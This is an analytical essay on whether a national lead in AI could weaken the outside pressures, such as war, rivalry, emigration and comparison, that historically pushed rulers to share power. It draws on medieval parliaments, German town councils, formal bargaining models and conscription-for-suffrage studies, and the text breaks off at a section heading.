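# How a national lead in AI could change the balance of power and the way states are governed

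## What keeps a state and its ruler in check from outside?

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can impose its will on all the others. Scholars of international relations usually discuss it as a cause of war or peace, but it may also affect how governments treat their own people. A ruler with dangerous neighbours needs willing soldiers, solvent taxpayers and skilled workers, and those people can make demands in return. If one country gained a large enough lead in AI, its rivals might lose the means to threaten it or keep up with it, and its government would then have one less reason to restrain itself at home.

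Politicians already talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" International relations today are anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. According to the same paper, a state with a decisive advantage from artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy.

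An external constraint is anything outside a state's borders that makes some ways of ruling damaging or dangerous for its ruler, whether that ruler is a king, a party committee or an elected president. An internal constraint is anything inside them that limits the ruler, such as courts, elections, or the need for other people to carry out orders. Dictators face internal constraints too. Lian (2026) observes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance enforces nothing by itself, and that a regime's enforcers "can shirk, defect, or disobey." External constraints often work by creating internal ones. For example, a king who must pay for a war has to bargain with the people who hold the money.

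### Five channels

Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* gave a classic account of these outside checks in 1776. The Europe of his day consisted of many independent states with similar religion, language and manners. Gibbon thought a tyrant who met no resistance from his conscience or his subjects would still be restrained by the example of other rulers, the fear of censure, the advice of allies and the dread of enemies. The tyrant's victims could cross a border and find safety, a new career and perhaps the means of revenge. Rome's victims had no such refuge, because "the empire of the Romans filled the world."

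The pressures on Gibbon's list, plus one he leaves out, fall into five channels. It helps to separate them because AI might affect some and not others.

The threat of defeat in war is the most direct outside check on a ruler. A ruler who lets the state grow weak may lose a war, and with it territory or the throne. Napoleon III of France surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan on 2 September 1870, and two days later republicans in Paris proclaimed a republic.

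The need to match rivals constrains states even in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that states try to preserve their relative power because no central authority protects them and they can't be certain others will help. To keep up, a state needs people who are willing to fight, pay taxes and invent, and it has to offer them something in return. After Napoleon's army crushed Prussia in 1806, the Prussian king's reforming ministers decreed an end to serfdom, partly because they hoped free subjects would do more for the state than serfs. Gibbon's passage leaves out this pressure, but much of the argument about AI depends on it.

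People and capital can also leave. When Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, well over a hundred thousand of them fled, including many artisans and merchants, and the ruler of Brandenburg openly invited them to settle in his lands. External constraints like this give rulers a reason to avoid a policy, but some, like Louis, go ahead anyway.

Direct foreign pressure includes sanctions, loan conditions, public condemnation and, in extreme cases, force. US forces removed Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's ruler, in a raid in January 2026. Such pressure does not reliably improve government. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), foreign pressure for economic reform may push a regime toward more repression if its insiders have gained room to make demands on the leader.

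The last channel is comparison with better-governed states, which can discredit a government without any action by foreigners. Boris Yeltsin, then a rising Soviet politician, visited an ordinary supermarket in Houston in 1989 and later wrote in his memoirs that seeing its shelves made him despair for the Soviet people.

### AI leads and decisive advantages

An AI lead is the gap in AI capability between the most advanced country and the next. Analysts measure it in months, test scores, computing power, or how widely a country uses AI, and a country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how states compete over AI, assumes that a nation's total computing capability, measured in zettaFLOPS (a thousand billion billion calculations per second), determines its power in AI agents. This gives a single number, but it doesn't measure how well a country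 uses its chips.

A lead is harder to measure in time if AI speeds up research. In a 2026 paper on international security, OpenAI raises the possibility of a century's worth of military science every decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of military research at the old rate.

Diffusion shrinks a country's lead in AI, while compounding could enlarge it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the country that developed it to others, by trade, copying, publication or theft. The argument for compounding starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that a country that had automated physical work as well could spend its output on more artificial labour, which would produce more output to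 spend on still more labour. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate would itself keep rising.

Under ordinary growth, if the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same steady rate, the ratio stays at eight to one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that under superexponential growth, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time even if every country is on the same path, because the leader is further along it. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. A report by RAND, the American policy research organisation, examines when early leads in AGI become durable economic dominance and when they are only temporary gains.

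At the extreme, a lead becomes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 named a decisive strategic advantage, meaning "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination." *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a different definition, credited to a forthcoming work by Coates, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and "sustain that position indefinitely."

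Bostrom's definition requires the ability to dominate but does not say for how long. Coates's does not use the word "domination", but it requires a state to get its way through every lever of power, which is nearly as demanding, and to do so indefinitely, which is strict. A country that could have conquered everyone for three years, but held back and then lost its advantage, would have met Bostrom's definition for those three years and never met Coates's. Patell and Guest do not always use the strict reading, since they also discuss rivals who expect an American decisive strategic advantage to be temporary.

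They doubt that any leader in AI will reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept. Against a nuclear power, that would mean overcoming its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, since a dominant power might need to be secure against future attacks as well as present ones.

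### Why security from attack may be enough

A ruler who wants a free hand at home may need much less than domination of rival states. Security from attack, meaning a state's confidence that no rival can defeat it, may be enough. A rival with a surviving nuclear arsenal can prevent the leading state from dominating it, yet may be unable to win a war against that state without losses it would be unwilling to accept. Whether the leading state can dominate its rivals or is only safe from them matters enormously to the rivals' citizens. It may matter little to the leading state's own citizens, because the prospect of losing a war used to restrain their ruler, and that prospect is gone in both cases.

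Security from attack would remove the threat of defeat and foreign military pressure. A ruler who could not lose a war would also have less need to match rivals, and so less need for willing recruits. Other countries could still impose sanctions. As long as some better-run countries remained independent, people could also flee to them or compare their own government unfavorably with them. World domination could remove these remaining checks too, as Gibbon described in the case of Rome.

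The large nuclear powers, however, arguably have much of this security already. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies technology and international affairs, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on the balance of power than on "the balance of nerves", meaning which side has more resolve and will run the higher risk of escalation. If he is right, an AI lead would add less to such a state's safety from invasion than one might expect. It would have a larger effect on the need to keep up with rivals, which nuclear weapons never removed. The United States and the Soviet Union went on competing in conventional arms, technology and economic growth for some forty years after both had the bomb.

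### The argument, claim by claim

The case that a national AI lead would loosen the limits on government joins several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Rivalry between states restrains how rulers govern at home.
2. A large enough AI lead would end effective rivalry for the country that held it.
3. AI would also reduce a ruler's need for people, as soldiers, officials and workers.
4. Power inside the leading country would therefore become less constrained.

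Historians can test the claim that rivalry restrains rulers against past cases, but the claims about AI are forecasts. Writers who think a lead could end rivalry describe a military route and an economic one. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, considers a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Forethought asks whether a country could outgrow all the others economically, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

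Patell and Guest explain why foreign governments might distrust American promises. They write that present conduct might be a poor guide to a future in which AI has left the United States "dramatically less constrained by the international system." Officials and their aims also change, so foreigners may expect American intentions to harden as the country nears dominance. Patell and Guest are discussing how the country would treat its adversaries, but the argument above applies the same reasoning to how a government would treat its own citizens.

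*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies, which would reduce a ruler's need for people, among the things that could concentrate power both within and between countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the most direct link between a state's advantage over other states and power within that state. It argues that if superintelligence gives a state a decisive military advantage over other states, it also gives the few who control the system (a company, a project leader, or some part of the security establishment) a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, making a successful coup far more likely.

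These claims can be true independently of each other. A ruler could automate the police without the country leading the world in any field, and a country safe from attack could still staff its army with people who might refuse an order. Rivalry could also continue at full strength but stop restraining rulers, because the need to match rivals limits a ruler only as long as matching them takes human cooperation. If machines supply the troops, the tax base and the research, the ruler can keep competing without owing the population anything in return.

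Unconstrained power at home might also come first and make a dominant lead possible. Forethought expects that holding on to a lead would take a tightly coordinated effort to block diffusion, which the United States is not currently organised to make. A small group that had seized the country and ran it through obedient AIs could make that effort.

The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that courts, elections and habits of legality would not last without outside pressure. It is only that power would be less constrained, not that government would be worse. Gibbon admired several emperors who had no rival to fear and no effective check at home, but he complained that their subjects' happiness depended on the character of one man.

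### The counterclaim

Alexander Hamilton argued nearly the reverse in *Federalist No. 8*, written in November 1787 to urge New Yorkers to support the proposed US Constitution. If the American states split into rival confederacies, he wrote, the weaker ones would raise standing armies and strengthen their executives to make up for their smaller numbers. Their stronger neighbours would copy them out of pride and for their own safety, and before long every part of the country would have "the same engines of despotism" that had plagued Europe. Hamilton thought that war strengthens the executive at the expense of the legislature. He also thought that constant danger teaches citizens to see soldiers as protectors and then as superiors, at which point they are not far from accepting them as masters.

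His contrasting example was Britain, where the sea and a strong navy made invasion unlikely. Britain therefore kept only a small army at home, too small to overpower a population determined to resist. He thought that if the country had been on the continent, it would probably have fallen under the absolute power of one man. Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that a state whose lead made it safe could manage with less secrecy, fewer emergency powers and a smaller security apparatus.

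In both accounts of rivalry, competing states force one another to keep up. In the first, the ruler has to bargain with the people he needs, while in the second he gains an army and an excuse to take more power. The accounts may differ partly because they concern different kinds of government. Gibbon was thinking of a tyrant with no check at home, whom foreign opinion might at least restrain a little, and Hamilton was thinking of free states that could lose their freedom. Rivalry could therefore moderate a tyranny but militarise a free state.

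In Hamilton's British example, safety protected liberty because it came from a navy, which is poorly suited to controlling inland towns. An AI lead might instead provide safety through systems that a government could use just as effectively against its own people. *The Manhattan Trap* warns of this danger.

For the period before the lead is secure, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* anticipates uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. Patell and Guest discuss adversaries who might attack early to stop a decisive lead from forming. By Hamilton's reasoning, armies and executive power would grow during this period. He did not say whether a government that gained such powers in a time of danger would give them up once it was safe.

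## Did war force early rulers to share power?

The best evidence that rivalry restrains rulers comes from medieval Europe, where kings repeatedly had to ask their subjects for money to fight wars. A king normally lived on his own lands, customary dues and the profits of his courts, and he fought with feudal levies, troops that landholders owed him in return for their land. By the thirteenth century this was no longer enough. Levies were unreliable and armed infantry had become a danger to mounted knights, so kings hired more mercenaries, who wanted cash. Richard I of England (reigned 1189–1199) mostly got by on the levy and occasional requests for funds. His successor, John, taxed more heavily to pay for more troops, and over the following century kings increasingly asked for money from the council of nobles and knights that became Parliament.

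The German historian Otto Hintze, the American sociologist Charles Tilly and the political scientist Brian Downing built general theories on episodes like this. A ruler at war needed money that he could not seize, because he had few officials and no permanent army, so he had to bargain with the people who had it. Usually an assembly gained the right to approve extraordinary taxes (those beyond the ruler's customary income), and the ruler got the proceeds. Tilly did not think rulers wanted to give up power. In a passage quoted in *Political Regime Type and Warfare* (Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov, 2017), he writes that English kings conceded power to one group after another "in the course of persuading them to raise the money for warfare." But Hintze and Downing thought that the pressure of large land wars later helped monarchs push the assemblies aside.

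Rulers needed soldiers and credit as well as tax money. Downing stresses that knights and town militias obtained legal immunities and a voice in assemblies in return for fighting. David Stasavage, another political scientist, stresses credit. A war could cost far more in a year than taxes brought in, so rulers borrowed from rich merchants, who had good reason to fear that a sovereign would not repay them. Political rights for their towns gave the merchants some control over what the ruler did next. Rudolf I, the German king, made Augsburg a free city in return for the payment of a debt he had run up fighting the king of Bohemia.

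Taxpayers also needed some independence before they could bargain. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*, which follows 554 English boroughs over eight centuries, traces that independence to trade. In its account, royal tax collection was hurting commerce, so merchant towns paid the king more each year for the right to collect their own taxes. When a king later wanted extraordinary taxes for a war, he had to negotiate with these self-governing towns, and that led to seats for them in Parliament.

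### German towns and firstborn daughters

Examples like these can't show that war caused the concessions. Rulers with assemblies may have fought more wars, or wealth may have produced both the wars and the assemblies. Stasavage surveyed the research in 2016 and concluded that war and representation seemed to be causally linked, but that nobody knew which caused the other. In *Wars, Taxation and Representation* (2025), Becker, Ferrara and colleagues tested whether war led to representation in the towns of the German lands.

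Dortmund shows how war could lead a city's rulers to share power. A twenty-month siege in 1388 and 1389 left the city deep in debt, and it levied exceptional wealth taxes in 1393, 1395 and 1396. The citizens revolted, and in 1400 the city appeased them with six representatives on its council. Taxes stayed higher after the conflict, and some of the money went into a new church tower. The taxes came first and the citizens had to revolt to gain representation, so the bargain was hardly a calm negotiation.

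To see whether Dortmund was typical, Becker and colleagues used an encyclopedia of German towns to compile data on 2,340 towns for every decade from 1290 to 1710. They recorded each town's wars, sieges and occupations, the size of its council, whether citizens elected the council without interference from the local lord, and which taxes the town collected.

They then needed wars that broke out for reasons unrelated to the towns' own politics, and found them in disputes over noble inheritance. German noble lands normally passed to men, so a lord without a son might try to leave his lands to a daughter against the claims of male relatives. In 1496 Duke George of Bavaria-Landshut named his firstborn daughter Elisabeth as his successor, in breach of a family agreement. Duke Albert of Bavaria-Munich, the heir under that agreement, refused to accept her, and in 1503 a destructive two-year war began.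 Nobles could not choose the sex of a first child, so some areas faced a higher risk of war than others essentially by chance.

The researchers divided the map into squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and picked the noble in each square with the most family ties to other nobles. If that noble's first child was a girl rather than a boy, the chance of war in the square over the next decade was 23 percentage points higher in the simplest analysis, and 34 points higher in one that allowed each town its own long-run trend. Both effects are large, given that the average chance of war was about 36 per cent. Two checks suggest that war was the link between daughters and councils. Daughters made no difference to the risk of war in towns under bishops, whose offices did not pass to their children, and a town's politics did not change when no war followed a daughter's birth.

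A war of this kind made citizens 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to elect their own council, according to the researchers' summary, though most of the individual estimates fall between 1.5 and 2.6 points. Since the baseline was only 2.2 per cent, war roughly doubled the chance of an elected council, but about nineteen towns in twenty still had none. Councils also grew by about two members, from an average of about five (counting towns without a council as zero). Craft guilds became about 13 percentage points more likely to hold a permanent seat, though that estimate is less certain because it rests on far fewer towns. Two decades after the war, councils were still more representative than their earlier trend would predict, so lords did not simply take back their concessions once the danger had passed.

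The results come from the decades in which a leading noble had a first child, about 5,100 of the 61,000 observations in the full data. They are evidence about how succession disputes among neighbouring lords affected town councils, not how wars between great powers affected national parliaments. Becker and colleagues found no link between daughters and recorded revolts, but they concede that a lord without a male heir may have looked weak to challengers at home as well as abroad. The estimates may therefore capture the effect of any threat to rulers. This matters for AI because a lead over foreign rivals would not by itself remove domestic ones.

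### A model of the bargain

If danger pushes rulers to bargain, more danger ought to push them harder. The political scientists Brenton Kenkel and Jack Paine built a mathematical model in which this holds only up to a point. It has two players, a ruler and a wealthy elite, who move in this order:

1. The ruler decides whether to rule absolutely or to concede powers to a parliament. A parliament gives the elite a larger share of the country's wealth, at the ruler's expense.
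2. The ruler demands a fixed tax for defence. The elite can pay or refuse, and an elite with movable wealth can leave.
3. If the elite pays, the ruler may be tempted to pocket the money. A parliament has some chance of forcing him to spend it on defence, while nothing binds an absolute ruler.
4. An outside enemy attacks and either wins or loses. If it wins, the ruler loses everything, and so does an elite that stayed.

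θ is the strength of the threat and Δ is the military improvement that the tax buys. The country survives with probability 1/(1 + θ) without the money and (1 + Δ)/(1 + Δ + θ) with it. Funding multiplies the chance of survival by (1 + Δ)(1 + θ)/(1 + Δ + θ), which rises as the threat grows. The table sets Δ at 1. Its last two columns add invented figures for the ruler's wealth. He keeps 60 of every 100 units under absolute rule, and 50 if he concedes a parliament that can always make him spend the tax on defence.

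| Threat (θ) | Survival without funding | Survival with funding | Funding multiplies survival by | Ruler's expected wealth, absolute and unfunded | Ruler's expected wealth, with parliament and funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 95.2% | 1.05 | 54.5 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 1.83 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

When the threat θ is 0.1, conceding a parliament would take a sixth of the ruler's wealth and make him only about 5% more likely to survive, so he does better to govern alone with a weak army. With these figures, he gains from conceding a parliament only if the funding it brings multiplies his chance of survival by more than 60/50, or 1.2, which happens once θ passes 0.5.

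A country whose AI lead had made it safe from attack would belong in the top row, or above it. Its ruler would have little to gain from sharing power. He might still keep an existing parliament, since abolishing it could mean a fight at home, and the model covers only the decision to create one.

Under a threat as severe as the one in the bottom row, a ruler may get the money without conceding a parliament. The row seems to favour parliament strongly because a ruler with no other way to raise money gains a good deal by conceding one. Suppose the elite are landowners and the tax is 12 units. They cannot take their estates abroad, so if they refuse to pay, their land stays exposed to the invader. At a threat of 1, landowners with 40 units refuse to pay an absolute ruler, because they expect to keep 20 units if they refuse and 18.7 if they pay, even though he would spend the money on defence.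 If he concedes a parliament and their share rises to 50, they pay, because they expect to keep 25.3 by paying and 25 by refusing.

When the threat is 10, the same landowners expect 4.7 if they pay an absolute ruler and 3.6 if they don't. They can no longer credibly refuse to pay the tax, so the ruler gets his army without conceding anything. With these invented numbers, the bargain works only for threats between about 0.9 and 1.5. Other numbers would widen or narrow that range, but in the model very strong threats always prevent the bargain with landowners.

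Merchants, unlike landowners, can move or hide their wealth, which is in ships, goods and coin. We assume that leaving would save half of what they own. At a threat of 1, the results are the same as for the landowners, and the bargain holds. At a threat of 10, merchants with 50 units save 25 by leaving and can expect only 6.3 if they stay and pay, even with a parliament that guarantees honest spending. No concession will persuade them to fund a war the ruler will probably lose. Landowners do not have the option of leaving, so they pay at this threat level even without a parliament.

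France during the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453) looks like the landowners' case. English armies occupied large parts of the country, and in 1356 they captured King John II. French nobles bore the war taxes directly, or indirectly because taxing peasants left less for their lords to collect. In 1439 the Estates-General, the national assembly, agreed to a large land tax to reform the army and drive the English out. Charles VII never summoned it again in the remaining 22 years of his reign, but he kept levying the tax. In 1445 he used the revenue to create the first regular paid professional army in medieval Europe.

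The Hanseatic League of north German trading towns parallels the merchants' case. The towns' goods travelled long distances past many lords who might tax or rob them, and no German prince was strong enough to protect the whole route, so Lübeck and its neighbours organised their own protection. Their main weapon was the blockade, and in 1370 they won a war against Denmark. They exited through self-defence rather than emigration, which still deprived princes of revenue.

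Nobody can measure θ for fifteenth-century France, so cases like these illustrate the model without really testing it. The model is still useful because it explains how similar dangers could lead to a parliament in one country and to absolute rule in another.

### Standing armies and the decline of parliaments

Between the sixteenth century and the French Revolution, many European assemblies lost the powers they had won. The political scientists Gary Cox, Mark Dincecco and Massimiliano Onorato traced 103 territories, across nine monarchies, where a parliament controlled taxation and the crown controlled spending in 1500. By 1789 only 39 per cent still had that arrangement. The crown had taken control of both in 52 per cent, and parliament had done so in 9 per cent. Territories that had recently fought a foreign war were more likely to turn absolutist. Yet the same scholars found that, between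 1000 and 1600, rulers who had recently been at war were more likely to call their first parliament.

Historians usually attribute the reversal to the Military Revolution, a set of changes that began around 1500. Cannon forced states to build new kinds of fortress, and professional infantry with firearms replaced knights and feudal levies. In the seventeenth century the largest French armies were 3.8 times the size of those of the 1470s, and the largest Spanish armies were 15 times the size. Spain's wars cost 4.5 times as much per year in the 1590s as in the 1540s.

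Rulers therefore asked their assemblies for much larger sums, and the assemblies had more reason to refuse, because a ruler could turn a permanent army on the taxpayers who had funded it. In Kenkel and Paine's terms, the tax rose while parliament became less likely to be able to hold the ruler to his promises. Some rulers bypassed their assemblies through administration as well as force. Princes in the Holy Roman Empire set up their own treasuries, which raised more revenue without involving the early parliaments.

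Brandenburg, the core of the later kingdom of Prussia, shows how a fair bargain could end in coercion. In the sixteenth century its ruler was little more than its largest landowner. Frederick William, who came to power in 1640, at first had no strong army, so he had to negotiate for revenue. In 1653 he made a deal with the Estates, an assembly that the nobles dominated. The Estates granted him taxes for six years, and in return he confirmed the nobles' exemption from taxes, their control over their peasants and their standing as the governing class.

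In 1653 the Estates of Brandenburg made a sensible deal with their ruler, Frederick William, but the money they granted him helped to pay for the standing army that later let him break it. When Sweden and Poland went to war in 1655, he put that army in the field and asked for more money. The Estates refused because they saw the war as no concern of theirs, and he used his soldiers to collect the taxes anyway. The Estates never regained the power they lost.

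The sea helped protect England from invasion, which made it harder for a king to claim that refusing him money would put the country at risk of one. Charles I asked Parliament five times between 1625 and 1629 for money to fight his wars and got it only twice. His son James II came closer to escaping Parliament's control. Parliament granted him the ordinary taxes for life, and a boom in colonial trade made them yield far more than expected. He built an army of about 40,000 men without Parliament's approval and tried to pack the House of Commons with supporters.

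Unlike Frederick William, James had no nearby war to give the army a purpose, and he quartered its soldiers in towns across the country, which made the army hated. In 1688 the Dutch ruler William of Orange invaded with considerable English support, and James fled. Parliament went on to take control of spending as well as taxation.

England's history therefore supports both Gibbon's and Hamilton's accounts of rivalry. Safety from invasion helped Parliament resist its kings for most of the century, as Hamilton thought, but it took a foreign army to remove the king who came closest to overpowering Parliament.

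Parliaments elsewhere in western Europe revived in the nineteenth century, and this time they usually controlled spending too. Kenkel and Paine think changes within each country mattered more to this revival than war did, though historians debate whether mass conscription helped widen the vote.

### Did parliaments cause the wars?

Parliaments might also have led to more war, if they made it easier to fight. Blank and colleagues recorded more than 900 conflicts between European states from 1200 to 1800, and classed a state as parliamentary if it had a representative assembly with control over taxation. Only 22 states ever met that description, yet at least one of them took part in 79 per cent of the conflicts.

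Geography explains some of this, since many parliamentary states were close together in western Europe, but the pattern also held among neighbours. In an average decade, the estimated chance that one parliamentary state attacked a parliamentary neighbour was 2.4 per cent, against 0.28 per cent for two absolutist neighbours. Wars also tend to spread through alliances. When the researchers allowed for that in a separate analysis of all pairs of states, the gap shrank from almost ninefold to a little over twofold.

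One explanation for the link between war and parliaments is that parliaments helped rulers to tax and borrow but usually left the decision to fight with the ruler. A king who shared power over taxes could afford more wars, and nobody had enough power to stop him from starting them. The link would then exist even if war had never forced a ruler to give up any power.

The finding also bears on Becker and colleagues, who assume, mostly based on research on modern states, that autocratic rulers fight more. They conclude that a plain comparison of towns would understate war's effect on representation. If autocratic rulers fought less before 1800, the comparison would overstate it. Their main result doesn't depend on which is right, because it relies on whether a noble's first child was a girl, which no town council could influence.

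The gap between the two methods' estimates needs another explanation. The plain comparison links war to a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in elected councils, far below the estimate based on daughters. Becker and colleagues think succession wars among prominent nobles were probably larger and more expensive than most, which may explain the gap. If so, the higher estimate describes the effect of expensive wars, and an ordinary border raid may have done much less for representation.

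### Latin America and Africa

War did much less to build strong states in Latin America and Africa than in Europe. Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar (2016) review the main explanations in *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*. The sociologist Miguel Ángel Centeno argues that Latin American countries mostly fought limited wars, which did not require mobilising the whole society. Governments paid for them more with debt than with taxes. Elites were often divided, and societies were often split along racial lines, so war tended to damage what administration there was. Much of the debt was owed to foreign lenders, who, unlike merchants in Augsburg, had no use for a seat on the council.

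Precolonial Africa had plenty of land and relatively few people. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argues that Africans under pressure from a ruler or an enemy could often move away instead of fighting, and that rulers had less reason to fight over territory. This resembles the merchants' exit in Kenkel and Paine's model, except that here it was people who moved. European colonisers then drew borders and agreed to respect them, so they did not need to build up government in the interior to defend it.

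According to Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg, international recognition after 1945 protected African states that had weak control over their populations. Their rulers had little reason to build honest tax offices or competent bureaucracies, because their states would survive without either.

Not everyone accepts that South America and sub-Saharan Africa are exceptions. Cameron Thies found that long-running rivalries between states were associated with higher taxes in South America in the twentieth century and in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 2000. Wars between South American states had no significant effect, while civil wars reduced what governments could collect. He therefore thinks lasting danger matters more than occasional fighting.

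Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar tested whether rivalry led governments to tax more, using data from 1815 to the present. Up to 1945, rivalry by itself had no significant effect. Taxation is only half of the old bargain, since a government can raise taxes without offering representation. But if rivalry doesn't make a government tax more, it gives taxpayers no new occasion to demand a say.

After 1945, the effect of military pressure depended on what kind of government a country already had. Democracies with strong allies cut taxes at first and shifted money towards social programmes, and over time their citizens accepted higher taxes. Autocracies with strong allies took as much as they could in the short term and failed to build lasting tax systems.

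## Did mass armies and modern threats widen or narrow political rights?

Medieval kings bargained mainly with property owners, but by the twentieth century governments at war also needed millions of men who owned no property. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13 per cent of its population, while France and Germany each drafted roughly 20 per cent of theirs. Near the end of the war, the British Parliament gave the vote to all adult men and many women, which raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that governments conceded the vote because they needed men to fight.

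### Why conscripts might need the vote

A government can conscript soldiers, but it can't watch them closely enough to make them fight hard. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, officers catch only some of the soldiers who hold back, so a soldier with nothing to lose will hold back. The ruling elite can give soldiers something to lose by promising them a share of the country's income, which they forfeit if caught. The promise has to cover the years after the war, but the elite needs soldiers less in peacetime and so has an incentive to stop paying. Soldiers can foresee this, but if they have the vote, they can set taxes themselves rather than rely on the elite's promise.

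An elite that breaks its promise will lose the next war, because nobody will fight for it again. How much that matters depends on how soon the next war is likely to come. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a new war is fairly likely just after the last one and much less likely once peace has settled. The elite only has to grant the vote once, just after a war, while it is still afraid, but it would have to keep up voluntary payments through the long quiet years as well, when it has less to fear.

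Some invented numbers show what follows. The elite earns 100 a year, and soldiers will fight only for benefits that cost the elite 20 a year. The chance of war is 50 per cent in the year after a war and 10 per cent a year in settled peace. The elite values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so keeping its promise forever is worth 80/(1 − 0.9), or 800. If it breaks the promise, it keeps the full 100 a year until the next war, and afterwards loses a share L of its income for good. The value of having broken the promise is then:

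- in a year of war, W = 100 + 900(1 − L)
- in the year after a war, U = 100 + 0.9(0.5W + 0.5P)
- in settled peace, P = 100 + 0.9(0.1W + 0.9P)

| Income lost in a defeat (L) | Keeping the promise | Breaking it just after a war (U) | Breaking it in settled peace (P) | What soldiers will believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 800 | 851 | 893 | No promise |
| 40% | 800 | 761 | 830 | A promise of the vote |
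| 60% | 800 | 642 | 744 | A promise of payments, without the vote |

If defeat would cost the elite 25 per cent of its income, it would rather pay than lose the war, but it would do better by breaking its promise and hoping for a long peace. Soldiers therefore don't believe it, and it concedes nothing. At 40 per cent, it would keep a promise to grant the vote just after a war, but it would stop voluntary payments once peace had settled. At 60 per cent, it fears defeat enough to keep paying even in peacetime, so it can use money to motivate its soldiers and keep power. With these numbers, the elite gives up power only if defeat would cost it between about 34 and 47 per cent of its income.

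Kenkel and Paine's model of medieval parliaments also makes concessions most likely at moderate levels of threat, but for a different reason. In their model, a severe threat leaves landowners unable to refuse a tax, whereas here it makes the ruler's promises believable.

Ticchi and Vindigni's example of severe threat is Prussia, and later Germany, which had few natural borders and powerful neighbours on both sides. Its rulers made economic concessions, from the end of serfdom to the sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced in the 1880s, but real power stayed with the elite until 1918. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote instead. American Republicans argued that Black men had earned the vote by fighting for the Union, and General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied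 the ballot."

These examples are difficult to judge because nobody measured how much each elite stood to lose. Ticchi and Vindigni put Britain and the United States in the middle range because of their geography, but the same geography could justify putting them in the lowest range, where the model predicts no concessions. Four of the countries on their list of wartime and post-war suffrage reforms (Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands) were neutral in the First World War. Their governments may have feared a war, but they did not have to reward men for fighting one.

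### Conscription and suffrage around the world

Political scientists at Lund University in Sweden tested the idea of a bargain with conscripts on data from many countries. They compared it with a rival explanation, that governments extend rights because conscription arms men who might revolt. If governments widen the vote to compensate soldiers, they should do so mainly during wars, when soldiers are risking their lives. If governments fear revolution, the pressure should peak when the fighting stops and armed men come home, and it should produce other democratic reforms besides a wider vote.

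The Lund team used records from 1817 to about 2000 and kept only the years in which a country still denied some men the vote. This left 1,371 country-years, during which governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. The team controlled for income, economic growth, urbanisation, the distribution of farmland, and government revenue from oil and minerals.

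Conscription alone made no clear difference. In a country without it, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in both peace and war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. "Wartime" here includes the year after a war, but the result held when the team excluded that year and when they compared each country only with itself at other times.

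They then looked at reforms that gave the vote only to women. Hardly any state conscripted women, so a link between conscription and these reforms would have suggested that something else explained the pattern. They found no such link. Women did sometimes gain from a wider bargain, as in 1917, when Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses.

But the gains were limited to the vote. The researchers found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even just after wars, which counts against fear of revolution as the main explanation. Conscription also did not protect democracies from military coups, although General George Marshall had told the US Congress after the Second World War that citizen-soldiers were a guarantee against them. Argentina conscripted its soldiers for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments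 in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

In Germany, men gained the vote without gaining control of the government. After the Franco-Prussian War, Bismarck let all men over 25 vote for the new national parliament, which the Lund team count as a case of the bargain with conscripts. Ticchi and Vindigni count it as a counterexample, because an upper chamber under Prussian control held the real power and Prussia's own elections gave far more weight to the votes of the rich. In 1917, when the Kaiser needed his people to go on fighting, he promised to abolish Prussia's weighted voting.

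The figure of 11.9 per cent is rough because it rests on only 47 extensions, few of which can have come in wars fought by conscripts. The Lund team also concede that an unmeasured cause could explain the link. Still, this is the best evidence that ordinary people gained politically because governments needed their service, and it suggests that the gain depended on the service being dangerous.

### The rise and decline of the mass army

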